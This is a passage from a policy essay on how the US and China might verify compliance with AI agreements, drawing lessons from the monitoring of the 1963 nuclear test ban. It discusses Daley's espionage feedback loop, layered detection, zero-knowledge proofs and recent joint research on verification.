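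Daley derives a feedback loop from this. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the first government more afraid of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because the same software that helps find a hidden training run also helps extract secrets from the data.

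The American debate of 1963 shows the domestic part of this loop. Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the disarmament agency, defended the administration's test ban proposals in a newspaper letter. Senator Thomas Dodd answered that the science of deception had advanced faster than that of detection, and that the proposed inspections offered no guarantee against cheating. FAS reprinted the exchange in its March newsletter. No set of instruments could have met Dodd's standard, because he objected to any chance that a series of tests would escape detection.

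But American demands fell as seismology improved. According to the same newsletter, scientists had cut their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes resembling explosions of a given size to a half or a third of the earlier figure, and had learned to identify more of them from a distance. Wiesner was even prepared to give up the black boxes. Better monitoring in this case reduced the need for access, contrary to what Daley's loop would predict. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the Americans learned nothing about missiles from a better seismometer outside the Soviet Union, whereas better analysis of a data centre's records could reveal other secrets.

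Daley's main remedy is filterability, his term for a monitoring system's ability to separate information about compliance from everything else. Before using a device, the parties would test how much it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. They would also limit how long anyone could keep the data, and let the inspected side check what information had left the building. The black boxes came close to meeting this standard because a record of ground movement reveals little besides compliance. A network tap is far from meeting it because it has to handle secret data to check a claim.

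Cryptographers have a partial solution in zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what the rival learns from the exchange, but it cannot stop the rival from combining the answer with other intelligence. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

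Daley also wants independent experts to test claims that a device can be fooled, using agreed assumptions and disclosing who pays them. Some of this work would have to stay secret so that it doesn't teach people how to cheat. He also wants governments and companies to test devices together before negotiators commit to positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its ideas in the 1996 test ban treaty, but the work took two decades. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially. He expects all these measures to slow the loop but not end it.

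### The case for building the tools now

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because one layer can catch what another misses. If six independent layers each had a one-in-three chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 91 per cent of the time, so no single device would have to be perfect or especially intrusive. That figure is somewhat too high, because the layers can fail together. A secret data centre would escape all three technical layers, and a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower rewards and interviews. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power. They would exempt small computing projects, and where a monitoring device could also enforce the rules, they would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

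Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. They suggest turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and checking these through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. This partly answers Daley, since a narrower claim usually takes less data to check. They write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and companies.

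Joint research risks giving away secrets, but work on verification may carry less of that risk than most. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify verification as one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by Ben Harack at Oxford, involved researchers from more than 20 institutions, including a centre that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation. The field is still small, and several people and institutions appear on more than one of these papers, so agreement among the papers is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

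On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, according to amodo's newsletter *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo argues that such technology would let the United States and China slow down together without naive trust, and points to what verification achieved for nuclear weapons.

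A government could grant the developers' request without first agreeing to any limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could fund the work. Companies could volunteer some of their data centres for trials, and outside teams could try to defeat the devices. In 1963 the two governments stopped needing the seismic stations before they had agreed where to put them, and neither had tested one on the other's soil.
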